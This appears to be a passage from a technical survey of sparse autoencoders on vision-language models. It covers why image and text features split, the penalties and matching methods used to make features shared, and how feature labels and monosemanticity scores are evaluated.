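The formula for the text error is the same, with ψ in place of φ. The sum of the two errors is lowest when w lies halfway between φ and ψ, at (0.87, 0.5). Both dot products are then √0.75, or about 0.87, so the error in each modality is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 times the mean of z². Using φ itself as the shared direction would give a higher total, with no error for images but 0.75 times the mean of z² for text.

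If a concept's image and text directions have a cosine similarity ρ between 0 and 1, a single feature halfway between them loses (1 − ρ)/2 of the mean squared activation in each modality, or half the cosine distance. At the average distance for the COCO categories, the loss is about 26%. In this simplified case, training penalties that force the two modalities to share a feature lead to the same direction and the same error.

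### When the dictionary is too small

An SAE with fewer than 2n features has to merge some directions. Lee and colleagues prove, in the same simplified setting, that reconstruction is best when the directions are grouped to lose the least squared activation and each group is represented by the one direction that fits it best. Merging two equally strong directions with cosine ρ adds 1 − ρ to the total error, regardless of what the directions mean.

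Suppose the directions for a seen jet and a written jet have a cosine of 0.5, while those for a seen jet and a seen helicopter have a cosine of 0.8. Merging the two jet directions adds an error of 0.5, but merging the two picture directions adds only 0.2. An SAE that is one feature short would therefore have a lower error if it merged pictures of jets and helicopters than if it merged the picture of a jet with the word. A small dictionary may have fewer split concepts, but it can also have features that mix unrelated ones.

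An SAE can use far fewer features than its dictionary contains. Of the 12,288 features in each of Kaushik and colleagues' standard SAEs, 5,258 never activated on the test pairs for SigLIP2, and 9,673 never did for AIMv2.

In practice, training does not always find the best arrangement, even when the SAE has more than enough features. Lee and colleagues generated artificial vectors from 1,024 shared concepts with two directions each, 512 concepts found only in images and 512 found only in text. Their shared SAE had 8,192 features for these 3,072 directions, yet it still merged the two directions of a concept when they were close but not identical. This may be because each vector contained about 15 concepts plus noise, which makes small differences in direction hard to detect. The theory therefore explains why splitting a concept can be the better arrangement, but it can't predict exactly which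 concepts will split.

### How the two explanations fit together

The two theorems don't conflict, because they make different assumptions about how many features may be active. Kaushik and colleagues allow one more active feature than the split dictionary needs, and the construction in their proof is impossible under Lee and colleagues' limit of one active feature in total.

The jet with a cosine of 0.5 makes this concrete. Both solutions need two dictionary entries and both reconstruct the written jet exactly:

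| Dictionary | Activations for the written jet | Active features | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 1 on "written jet" | 1 | 1 |
| Unsplit | 0.5 on "seen jet", 0.87 on the remainder | 2 | 1.37 |

Both dictionaries encode the picture of the jet equally sparsely. For the word, the unsplit dictionary uses two of the k active features allowed in a TopK SAE and incurs a 37% larger penalty in an L1 SAE. Because the picture and the word have different directions, the pressure towards sparsity in both common designs favours the split. If the directions were identical, one feature would represent both without a remainder.

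This also means that an unsplit dictionary doesn't necessarily describe the model more accurately. The remainder feature in the example represents whatever is present for a jet in text but absent for a jet in an image, and it may be hard to name. Two features for one concept are easier to label, but someone who finds only one of them will miss the concept's uses in the other modality.

### How good is the evidence for different directions?

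A decoder direction is only an estimate of the direction the model uses. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that rarely used features change almost completely between training runs, so some of the distance between image and text features may be noise. Lee and colleagues checked this by training two SAEs per modality with different random seeds and keeping pairs of features with a correlation of at least 0.6.

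| Features compared | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Image and image, different seeds | 0.168 |
| Text and text, different seeds | 0.170 |
| Image and text, all pairs | 0.56 |
| Image and text, both among the most stable 10% | 0.34 |
| Image and text, both among the most stable 5% | 0.27 |

If the errors of the image and text SAEs are independent and as large as the first two rows suggest, they account for only about 0.09 of the 0.56 distance between modalities. This probably underestimates the noise, because the first two rows include only pairs where both training runs found the same feature, which favours reliable features. For the most stable features, the distance between modalities falls by half, which corresponds to an angle of about 43 degrees.

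This fall may mean that the larger distances are mostly noise, or that the stable features belong to common concepts, which contrastive training is expected to align better. A shared direction would lose about 14% of the mean squared activation at a distance of 0.27, compared with 28% at 0.56. The mismatch looks real, but the average figures may overstate it for the features that matter most. The stable pairs are only about 4% of all pairs, so they are not typical.

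Co-activation is also an imperfect guide to meaning. An image feature for baseball bats and a text feature for the word "baseball" would be active on many of the same pairs, although they stand for different things and could well have different directions. Lee and colleagues matched features one-to-one by co-activation and compared the matches with the features they had chosen from the object labels. The two methods agreed for 29 of the 65 categories.

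The object labels avoid this problem, but the best image feature for a category may be broader or narrower than the best text feature. If one responds to all dogs and the other mainly to puppies, some of the distance between them comes from a difference in meaning. So 0.511 is a reasonable estimate of how far apart the most useful image and text features for a category are, but not a clean measurement of how far apart a single concept's image and text directions are.

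### Split features in generating models

Lee and colleagues leave the question to future work for models such as LLaVA. Complete splits seem to be rare in these models. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 93% of the features of an ordinary SAE on the residual stream were active in both modalities in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91% in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 99.6% in InternVL3-8B.

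However, most of these features do not seem to represent the same concept in images and text. For each feature, the study took up to 50 images and 50 texts that activated it most strongly, and compared the images' average CLIP vector with the texts' average.

| Model | Similarity to the same feature's texts | Similarity to other features' texts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.291 | 0.266 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.293 | 0.264 |
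| InternVL3-8B | 0.304 | 0.271 |

A feature's images matched its own texts only slightly better than they matched the texts of other features. CLIP's modality gap keeps all of these numbers low, so the difference between the columns matters more than the values themselves. An SAE trained specifically to share features reached about 0.35 and 0.23, so a wider difference is possible on this measure. The measure may still underestimate how well images and texts match for a feature that represents a small detail, because they can differ in most other ways.

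Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to have the same problem. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* reports that ordinary SAEs struggle to learn consistent concepts across modalities, although images and text do not activate separate sets of features. One suggested cause is that a feature's image patches can mix an object with its background, which may also make its text activations harder to summarize as one concept. The best-documented problem in generative models is therefore one feature with two meanings. This can occur alongside the modality split. For example, the word "jet" might activate a feature that also responds to pictures of kitchens, while pictures of jets activate a different feature. Lee and colleagues' result about small dictionaries may explain this, but nobody knows how many directions these models use, so it is unclear whether the dictionaries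 are too small.

The evidence on directions is more indirect. Text-derived directions failed to steer LLaVA-NeXT-7B's visual tokens, which fits a mismatch between the modalities. But Rajaram and colleagues attribute the failure to features from text becoming more common in the later layers, where the model no longer relies on the visual tokens. They also had human raters describe a small sample of SAE features, separately for images and for text, and the descriptions matched more often in later layers. This fits the finding that text SAEs describe visual tokens better in the later layers of Gemma models, and suggests that the split may depend on the layer.

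Researchers could test this with Lee and colleagues' method by training separate SAEs on visual and text tokens at several layers and measuring the angles between matching features. Matching would be harder than in CLIP, because a picture has hundreds of visual tokens and none of them is paired with a particular word. Researchers would also have to run the captions through the model without their pictures, so that no visual information reached the text tokens.

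## Which methods make features shared, and what do they cost?

An ordinary SAE's training loss does not reward using one feature for both a picture and its caption, so several groups have looked for ways to produce shared features. Most add a term to the loss or change the architecture. Lee and colleagues instead train separate SAEs on images and text and match the features afterwards. Forcing features to be shared usually makes reconstruction somewhat worse, and nearly every method needs images paired with matching text.

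### Penalties added to a single SAE

Kaushik and colleagues add a group-sparse penalty to a TopK SAE. For an image vector x and the vector y of its caption, the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ √(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations of feature i on the image and the caption. If the image activates one feature with strength 1 and the caption activates a different one with strength 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If both activate the same feature, it is √2, or about 1.41. The SAE also has a separate bias for each modality.

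They combine the penalty with cross-modal masking. At each training step, they mask the same random set of features (about 20% of the dictionary for CLIP) for both an image and its caption before applying TopK, so the active features for both come from the same remaining set. Masking also lets features that TopK rarely selects become active, which may be why it reduces the number of dead features.

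Kaushik and colleagues tested the result with zero-shot classification, which matches images to class names by their features. On ImageNet, accuracy with CLIP rose from 30.3% for a plain SAE to 35.4% with the penalty and 37.3% with both the penalty and masking. This was still far below the accuracy of CLIP's original vectors. On SigLIP2, the number of features active in both modalities more than doubled, from 3,206 to 6,972, but accuracy rose only from 45.1% to 48.1%. The number of shared features is therefore a poor measure of how useful they are for connecting images with text.

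Dictionary size and the number of active features also matter. In a further comparison, an SAE with a weaker penalty and less masking reached 36.1% with 8,192 features, 32 of them active. A plain SAE reached 35.7% with 2,048 features, 64 of them active. Much of the gain therefore doesn't require a penalty, although a smaller dictionary may merge unrelated concepts.

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* introduces the equal-energy alignment penalty. In slightly simplified notation, the loss is

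L = reconstruction error − β × average cos(a, b)

where a and b are the lists of feature activations for an image and its caption. The penalty demands more than the equal-energy criterion, because it compares each image with its own caption and would become much worse if the captions were shuffled.

Dhimoïla and colleagues applied the penalty to matching-pursuit SAEs on six joint embedding models. They tried weights from 0.000001 to 0.1 and kept the largest that lowered explained variance by less than 0.05. Reconstruction error rose 16% on the smaller CLIP model, from 0.141 to 0.163, and stayed at 0.115 on SigLIP2.

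They again measured the benefit as the ratio of shared to single-modality features' contributions to the total Bridge score. This ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.23 on the smaller CLIP model. They describe the increase as more than tenfold across models, but on the other five it was between 1.6-fold and 3.9-fold.

Dhimoïla and colleagues tested the penalty on artificial data. When each shared concept had the same direction in both modalities, the penalty raised the accuracy of the recovered features' activation patterns from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the penalty. They take the second result as a sign that the penalty does not invent shared features. But if Lee and colleagues are right that many concepts in CLIP have two directions, the result also suggests that the penalty may do little for those concepts.

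### The weight at which two directions merge

Lee and colleagues calculated how strong each penalty must be to merge a concept's image and text directions. They used the simplified SAE from their analysis of the modality split, with one concept whose two directions have cosine similarity ρ. They wrote the equal-energy penalty as a reward for the product of the two activations, without first scaling the lists of activations to length one.

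With two separate features, reconstruction is perfect but the product is zero. With one feature halfway between the directions, the total error is (1 − ρ) times the mean squared activation, and the product is (1 + ρ)/2 times the same quantity. Merging is therefore worthwhile when λ(1 + ρ)/2 is greater than 1 − ρ, which gives a threshold of

λ* = 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The threshold is about 0.67 for a cosine of 0.5 and about 0.22 for a cosine of 0.8. Below the threshold the penalty has no effect on the best solution, and above it the two directions merge completely. Since one weight applies to the whole dictionary, a weight of 0.3 would merge the concept with a cosine of 0.8 but not the one with a cosine of 0.5.

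If the concept always has strength 1 and the cosine is again 0.5, the group-sparse penalty merges the directions at a weight of about 0.64. Above 1.22, both features switch off, because the error from leaving the concept out is smaller than the penalty for including it. To avoid this, Kaushik and colleagues choose the largest weight that keeps an average of at least 32 features active, which was 0.05 for CLIP.

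These thresholds depend on the scale of the activations and the loss, so they are not recommended settings. Dhimoïla and colleagues use a weight of only about 0.0001.

### One feature with two decoder directions

*VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses one encoder for both modalities and a separate decoder for each, so a shared feature has one decoder direction for images and another for text. Shen, Sun and colleagues chose this design to keep information about the modality out of the feature activations. It also suits a model that represents one concept along two directions, because the SAE doesn't have to use a direction halfway between them.

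The encoder activates a feature according to how close its weight vector w is to the input x:

activation = 2 − √(2 − 2 cos(x, w))

The square root is the distance between the two vectors after scaling both to length one. By the triangle inequality, a feature's activations on an image and a caption can't differ by more than this distance. If the cosine of the two vectors is 0.9, the activations differ by at most 0.45. At a cosine of 0.5, the limit is 1, half the possible range, so the guarantee is useful only for vectors that are already close. It also covers only the activations before TopK, and even a small difference in those can change which features TopK keeps.

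In joint embedding models, the vectors for a matching image and text are already somewhat similar, and VL-SAE uses them directly. For LLaVA, Shen and colleagues first average the visual tokens and the text tokens separately at one layer to get one vector for each. They then train an auxiliary autoencoder with an encoder and decoder for each modality. Its loss combines reconstruction error with InfoNCE, a contrastive loss of the kind used to train CLIP, which makes the intermediate vectors of a matching image and text similar. They train the SAE on those intermediate vectors.

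This method has drawbacks besides lower reconstruction accuracy. Averaging discards where a concept appears in the picture, so a feature can't be traced to a patch without further work. The contrastive step also makes it harder to learn about LLaVA from the features, because when a picture and a sentence activate the same feature, the similarity may have been present in LLaVA's activations or created by the auxiliary autoencoder.

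### Separate SAEs, matched afterwards

Lee and colleagues keep the image and text directions separate by training separate SAEs on images and text, without an alignment penalty. They then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching of features with the highest total co-activation correlation, and renumber the text features so that matched features have the same number. This doesn't change the decoder directions, so matching adds no reconstruction error.

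Maximizing the total can break up the strongest individual pair. Suppose the correlations are as follows:

| | Text feature "dog" | Text feature "pet" |
|---|---|---|
| Image feature "dog" | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Image feature "puppy" | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Matching the image feature "dog" with the text feature "dog" leaves "puppy" to be matched with "pet", for a total of 0.9. The algorithm would match the image feature "dog" with "pet" and "puppy" with "dog", because that gives a higher total of 1.3. One-to-one matching also has no natural way to handle a concept that one SAE represents with a single feature and the other with three.

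Lee and colleagues compared the methods on vectors from CLIP ViT-B/32. All methods had the same total number of parameters, so each separate SAE had about half as many features as a shared one. They trained the SAEs on CC3M and averaged the results over three runs. Recall@1 is the percentage of COCO images whose most similar caption, judged by feature activations, is a correct one.

| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Image-to-text Recall@1 (%) | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
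|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1 | 15.7 |
| Shared SAE with equal-energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7 | 13.0 |
| Shared SAE with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0 | 25.1 |

Matching features afterwards gives by far the best retrieval and, by design, ties with the unmatched SAEs for the lowest reconstruction error. The group-sparse penalty is slightly better at zero-shot classification, but its reconstruction error is 17% higher than the plain shared SAE's. The unmatched SAEs score close to zero because their features are numbered arbitrarily, so all of the cross-modal performance comes from the matching.

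The equal-energy penalty appears to do worse than the plain SAE, but its retrieval score varied by 1.9 points between runs, which is more than the difference between the two methods. In addition, Lee and colleagues used TopK SAEs, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues developed the penalty with matching pursuit. The result is therefore weak evidence against the original method.

High retrieval scores mean that matching images and captions have similar feature activations, which is close to what the Hungarian algorithm optimizes, but the matched features could still stand for different concepts. Lee and colleagues tested the matches more directly. For each of COCO's 80 object categories, they chose a text feature and added the matched image feature's direction to the vectors of pictures without the object, then checked whether the altered vectors were closest to pictures that contained it. Separate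 SAEs with matching did better on this test than either penalty, which means many of the matches must be at least roughly right.

### MA-SAE: separate banks for shared and unshared features

All the methods so far apply alignment to the whole dictionary, even though some features should belong to only one modality. For example, a feature for hedging phrases such as "appears to be" has no counterpart in a picture. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, instead divides the dictionary into vision, text and shared banks. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the vision and text banks have 6,144 features each (30% of the total), and the shared bank has 8,192 (40%).

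Hard gating restricts each token to the shared bank and the bank for its own modality. A visual token activates up to 27 features from the vision bank and 37 from the shared bank, and the text bank stays at zero. A text token uses the text and shared banks in the same proportions.

#### Why simpler alignment losses collapse

Gating allows both modalities to use the shared bank but does not make them use it in the same way. Penalizing the squared difference between the shared activations for an image and its text might not fix this, because the SAE could reduce the penalty to zero by switching off the shared bank and reconstructing images and text with their own banks. An undivided SAE could not do the same, because switching off all its features would ruin the reconstruction.

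Maximizing cosine similarity has a different trivial solution. If two shared features always have activations of 3 and 1, on every image and text, the cosine is always 1, although the features carry no information. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, is zero in the same case.

MA-SAE uses the Barlow Twins loss, which is based on correlations across samples. For each image-text pair, it averages each shared feature's activations over the visual tokens and separately over the text tokens. It then computes Cᵢⱼ, the correlation across a batch between feature i's average on images and feature j's average on text. The alignment loss is

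L_BT = average of (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ_off × average of Cᵢⱼ² for i ≠ j

The full training loss is the balanced reconstruction error plus 5 × L_BT. The first term of L_BT pushes each feature to rise and fall together in the two modalities, with a target correlation of 1. An inactive or constant feature can't reach this target because it doesn't vary. The second term, which has a small weight, discourages features from duplicating each other.

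For example, suppose a "zebra" feature has average activations of 4, 0, 0 and 4 on four images and 1, 0, 0 and 1 on their texts. The correlation is 1, so the penalty in the first term is zero. The feature would fail both the squared-difference and exact equal-energy conditions, because it is much stronger on images. If its text activations were 0, 1, 1 and 0 instead, the correlation would be −1 and the penalty would be (1 − (−1))² = 4.

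Training uses batches of only 32 samples, which makes these correlations noisy. Most batches may contain no zebras, so the loss is probably more useful for common concepts than for rare ones.

#### Feature quality

The MA-SAE study compared its method with three other SAEs, using the same layer, training data, dictionary size and number of active features. The first three measures are multimodal monosemanticity scores, which compare a feature's images with its texts, its images with one another, and its texts with one another. The last two measure how similar a feature's top images are to its own top texts (higher is better) and to other features' top texts (lower is better).

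| Model and SAE | Image–text | Image–image | Text–text | Own texts | Other features' texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-1.5-7B** | | | | | |
| Plain SAE | 0.160 | 0.467 | 0.618 | 0.291 | 0.266 |
| VL-SAE | 0.160 | 0.511 | 0.598 | 0.274 | 0.270 |
| Group-sparse | 0.172 | 0.507 | 0.615 | 0.297 | 0.274 |
| MA-SAE | 0.239 | 0.651 | 0.696 | 0.351 | 0.231 |
| **InternVL3-8B** | | | | | |
| Plain SAE | 0.184 | 0.532 | 0.631 | 0.304 | 0.271 |
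| VL-SAE | 0.136 | 0.521 | 0.500 | 0.264 | 0.251 |
| Group-sparse | 0.182 | 0.526 | 0.626 | 0.304 | 0.271 |
| MA-SAE | 0.239 | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.351 | 0.230 |

MA-SAE is best on every measure, and the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B are nearly the same. But its scores cover only the shared bank, while the other SAEs' scores cover their whole dictionaries. The study therefore also restricted each of the others to its 8,192 most strongly co-activating features on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In this fairer comparison, the plain SAE's image–text score was 0.190, and MA-SAE's advantage over it shrank by more than a third but was still substantial.

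Most of that improvement comes from the alignment loss. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, dividing the dictionary into banks raised the image–text score only from 0.160 to 0.173, and adding the Barlow Twins alignment loss raised it to 0.239. On InternVL3-8B, the banks alone slightly lowered the score. These experiments didn't test Barlow Twins with an undivided dictionary, so it is unclear how much the banks contribute to feature quality when the alignment loss is used.

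Text tokens can absorb visual information, so a feature could achieve a high correlation under the alignment loss by detecting the same visual information in both image and text tokens, rather than the meaning of the words. The published examples are some evidence against this, since features for zebras, pizza and double-decker buses are active on the matching words, but they are a small selection. Running the text without its image would be a better test. The comparison also leaves out reconstruction error, so it is unknown how much accuracy MA-SAE loses. The study mainly uses the shared bank to score how well an answer is grounded in the image.

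### What each method assumes

| Method | Where it needs matching images and text | Decoder directions per shared feature | Main choice made in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-sparse penalty | SAE training | One | Penalty weight and masking rate |
| Equal-energy penalty | SAE training | One | Penalty weight |
| VL-SAE | Auxiliary autoencoder, for generating models | Two | Similarity learned by the auxiliary autoencoder |
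| Matching afterwards | After SAE training | Two | One-to-one matches |
| MA-SAE | SAE training | One | Size of each bank |

Training on pairs assumes that a caption matches its image, but a caption usually mentions only part of a picture. Penalising disagreement on every pair therefore also encourages features for things that tend to occur together. A picture of a kitchen and a caption about cooking might share a feature even if the caption never mentions a kitchen. Matching features after training has the same weakness, but a researcher can inspect or redo the matches without retraining the SAEs. Kaushik and colleagues suggest applying their penalty to a small paired set and using reconstruction alone on unpaired data, but leave this for future work.

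Fixed banks also require guessing how many concepts the modalities share. If there are fewer shared concepts than features in the shared bank, the alignment loss may still push the remaining features to correlate. If there are more, the vision and text banks may each learn their own copy of a concept, because nothing in the loss prevents it. In MA-SAE, 39.9% of the dictionary was active in both modalities, almost exactly the 40% allotted to the shared bank. This figure therefore reflects the design and can't be used to estimate how many concepts the modalities share.

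### Do the methods work beyond CLIP?

Lee and colleagues tested matching features afterwards, and Dhimoïla and colleagues tested the equal-energy penalty. Both groups used only joint embedding models and leave open whether their methods would work in models that generate text. MA-SAE was developed in models that generate text, and Shen and colleagues applied VL-SAE to both kinds of model. In *Sparse Circuits of Vision Language Alignment*, Shu and Li also decompose LLaVA's vision and language activations jointly. They report strongly correlated pairs of vision and language features for concepts such as food and animals, and similar patterns in other architectures. *SAVERA* uses a correlation loss similar to that of Barlow Twins to connect a frozen DINOv2 to a frozen language model, not to explain an existing multimodal model.

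The group-sparse penalty has been tried on both CLIP and generating models, with much weaker results on generating models. In the MA-SAE comparison, it slightly raised the image–text score on both LLaVA models and slightly lowered it on InternVL3-8B. One possible reason is that CLIP provides one vector for an image and one for its caption, while a generating model has many tokens for each and no obvious way to pair them. The penalty's weight may also have been poorly suited to these models, so these results don't rule the penalty out.

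Kaushik and colleagues found better evidence of generality in audio. They trained the same kinds of SAE on CLAP, a joint embedding model for sound and text, using 30-second music clips with captions.

| Test | Plain SAE | Group-sparse | Group-sparse with masking | Original CLAP vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical genre, accuracy (%) | 37.6 | 70.5 | 67.2 | 71.0 |
| Instrument, accuracy (%) | 26.5 | 30.3 | 35.4 | 33.9 |
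| Text-to-music retrieval, mean reciprocal rank | 0.023 | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.075 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the accuracy loss in genre classification, a much larger gain than on ImageNet. Masking helped on the other two tests but lowered genre accuracy. On instruments, the masked SAE did better than the original vectors, so these scores measure how useful the features are for a task, not just how much of CLAP's information they preserve.

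These results suggest that the penalty isn't specific to images. But CLAP, like CLIP, trains on matching pairs, gives each input a single vector, and generates no text, so the penalty's success with music is better evidence about other joint embedding models than about LLaVA. The penalty can also be extended to three modalities by adding a third squared activation under the square root, but Kaushik and colleagues tested it on only two at a time.

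## How are features labelled, and how are the labels tested?

An SAE's features come without labels, so researchers usually use another model to label each feature by what its activating examples have in common. These labels fit the images they came from much better than chance. There is far less evidence that labels for visual features also fit new images.

### One feature from activation to label

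Zhang and colleagues built a labelling pipeline for LLaVA-NeXT-8B that later studies have adapted. Their example of feature 28 shows how it works.

1. They run 46,684 images through the model and record the feature's activation on each image's 576 base visual tokens.
2. They average the 576 activations and keep the five images with the highest averages.
3. They leave the most active patches of these images visible and black out the rest.
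4. They ask LLaVA-OneVision-72B, a much larger multimodal model, what the visible regions have in common. For feature 28, it answered that they consistently show railway tracks. It can also reply that it is unable to produce an explanation.
5. A smaller language model shortens the answer to "Railway tracks".
6. GroundingDINO-SAM, a system that finds and outlines objects from a written description, marks all the railway tracks in the image. The overlap between this outline and the active region is the area in both divided by the area in either. In the published example, it was 0.69.

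The first five steps produce the label and the last one tests it. Zhang and colleagues also used CLIP to score how similar the labels and images were, and asked GPT-4o and human experts to judge whether the labels fitted the active regions. The table gives the results by type of label. For comparison, five random images gave an overlap of at most 0.01 in every category.

| Type of label | Overlap | CLIP score | CLIP score, random images | Accepted by GPT-4o | Accepted by humans |
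|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 93% | 70% |
| Object | 0.19 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 84% | 85% |
| Part | 0.21 | 23.5 | 18.1 | 90% | 60% |
| Material | 0.39 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 100% | 95% |
| Texture | 0.21 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 85% | 80% |
| Colour | 0.10 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 92% | 60% |
| All | 0.20 | 23.6 | 18.2 | 89% | 75% |

Humans judged only 60 labels, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 64% to 86%. GPT-4o accepted a larger share of labels than the humans did, especially for colour, where the CLIP score was also barely above the random level.

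*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports that ImageNet pictures had an average CLIP score of 28.3 with the right class name and 18.5 with a random one. The average score for Zhang and colleagues' labels is about halfway between these, although the two studies may have used different versions of CLIP. That average could mean that most labels are roughly right, or that some are excellent and others useless.

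### What an overlap of 0.20 means

Very different features can have an overlap of 0.20. Suppose the label is "dog", and the active region and the dog share 20 patches and cover 100 patches between them:

- The feature may be active on 20 patches of a 100-patch dog and nowhere else. It might represent ears, so the label is too broad.
- It may be active on 100 patches, only 20 of which show the dog. The label then leaves out most of what activates the feature.
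- The dog and the active region may each cover 60 patches, so that the feature is active partly on the dog and partly beside it.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a label with a low overlap can still be accurate. Their feature for written words scored 0.10 and their feature for street lamps and signs scored 0.17. These scores may be low because the outlining system is bad at finding small or thin objects.

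The baseline of 0.005 is also easy to beat because, in five random images, the feature is usually inactive and the named object is usually absent. Beating it shows that the feature activates selectively on certain images, but not that the label names the right part of them. A harder baseline would keep the same images and move the active region to a random place. The overlap expected by chance would then be about 0.18 if the region and the object each covered 30% of the picture, and about 0.05 if each covered 10%. Materials such as grass or brick often fill much of a picture, which may explain part of their higher score.

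### Can a label be matched to its own images?

Lanza and colleagues used a stricter test on the first 5,000 features of the same SAE, 1,391 of which had been given a visual label by Zhang and colleagues' pipeline. The test used CLIP to compare each labelled feature's images with all the labels. The feature's own label came first in 15% of cases and was among the top five in 31%. By chance, it would come first less than 0.1% of the time. A label can fail this test and still be correct, since several features may have nearly identical labels.

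Lanza and colleagues argue that black masks remove too much context. With their own method, which adds each image's question and answer, the right label came first in 45% of cases and was in the top five in 79%. But their method produced only 470 visual labels, so each label had fewer competitors. The improvement also comes mostly from producing fewer bad labels, since 15% of 1,391 and 45% of 470 are both about 210 features. If the 45% also covers the 132 features they classed as multimodal, the figure for their method is about 270.

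### Describing each region before summarising

A model that labels a feature directly from masked images has to recognise fragments and compare them at the same time. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, the S²AE study, separates these tasks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each feature, it collects up to ten images and ten captions. Qwen3-VL-8B, a multimodal language model, describes the active region of each image separately, and Qwen3-30B, a text-only model, describes the active words in each caption. Qwen3-30B then summarises each set of descriptions in a short phrase and scores how well the two phrases match.

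At layer 5, this two-stage pipeline produced a summary for 98.8% of the ordinary SAE's features, compared with 66.4% when a 30-billion-parameter multimodal model was asked to summarise the examples directly. For a feature active on Big Ben, the direct method found nothing in common among the image regions, while the two-stage method gave "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire".

The 98.8% counts every feature whose images or captions yielded a summary phrase, whether or not the phrase is correct. The instructions make a phrase easy to produce. They let the summarising model ignore up to two descriptions that don't fit. One worked example in the instructions has ten descriptions: two of human eyes, two of surprised faces, one of a giraffe's leg, one of straw and four that failed. The recommended summary, "human eye with expressive features", fits at most four of them.

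A simple control would be to give the pipeline ten examples, each from a different feature. If it still found a common factor in most of these random sets, the 98.8% would mean very little.

The match between image and text labels is more informative. Among features with both, the labels matched for 29% to 33% of the ordinary SAE's features and 32% to 37% of S²AE's, depending on the layer. This standard is lenient because any score above zero counts as a match. Under the scoring instructions, "dog" and "dog tongue" score 0.7, and two different breeds score 0.5. Even so, the labels don't match for about two thirds of these features. For example, S²AE's feature for pictures of pugs has the text label "umpire", and its text feature for Pomeranians has an urban skyline as its image label.

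Some of these mismatches may come from bad labels rather than from features with two meanings. Zhang and colleagues' human check found that 75% of labels were right. If every feature had a single meaning and each label were right at that rate, with independent errors, both labels would be right for 56% of features, well above the observed share. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and pipelines, but it suggests that labelling errors don't explain all the mismatches.

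### The monosemanticity score

A feature's coherence can also be measured without naming it, by checking whether its activating examples resemble one another. Pach and colleagues define the monosemanticity score as

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. aₙ is the feature's activation on image n, rescaled so that the feature's lowest activation is 0 and its highest is 1. sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between images n and m according to a separate image encoder. This score uses the same weighting as Kaushik and colleagues' multimodal monosemanticity score, but compares images only with other images.

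Suppose a feature has activations of 5 and 4 on two pictures of pugs, 1 on a picture of an umpire and 0 on a picture of a bridge. The rescaled activations are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If the two pugs have a similarity of 0.9 and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the umpire, the score is

(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.16) = 0.65

If the feature were equally active on the umpire and both pugs, the score would fall to (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 0.37.

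Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgements on 1,000 pairs of features and neurons from image encoders such as CLIP's. They showed people the 16 images that activated each one most strongly and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. The majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement rose from 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. This is good evidence that the score measures visual similarity as people see it, but the study did not ask people to name the concept or predict where else the feature would be active.

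#### High scores and unfair comparisons

Pach and colleagues mainly report the score of the best feature in each SAE, which can be far above the average. In one SAE on CLIP's last layer, the best feature scored 0.89 and the average was 0.23. An SAE with fewer active features can also have a higher average score while explaining less of the variance. With one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37 and the explained variance was 31%. With 50 active features, the average score was 0.07 and the explained variance was 75%.

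The layer's original neurons scored about 0.01, but the comparison is probably unfair. Neurons in such a layer usually have nonzero values on every image, so after rescaling, most images get a middling weight. The score is then close to the average similarity between all the images, regardless of what the images that most strongly activate the neuron show. Consistent with this, the neurons' scores were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. A fairer comparison would use only each neuron's strongest activations.

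#### Why the choice of encoder matters

The score's effective minimum is the average similarity between all images, which depends heavily on the encoder. When Pach and colleagues compared images with CLIP instead of DINOv2, the average score rose from 0.01 to 0.48 for neurons and from 0.23 to 0.62 for the SAE. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that two images have an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3. Monosemanticity scores were also higher with CLIP.

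They propose an alternative that needs no encoder and measures the similarity of two images by the fraction of their active SAE features that they share. If one image activates features 1, 2 and 3, and another activates 2, 3 and 4, they share two of four features, so their similarity is 0.5. However, this measure relies on the SAE being tested. If several of its features activate on both pugs and umpires, images of the two would count as similar, and each of those features would look coherent.

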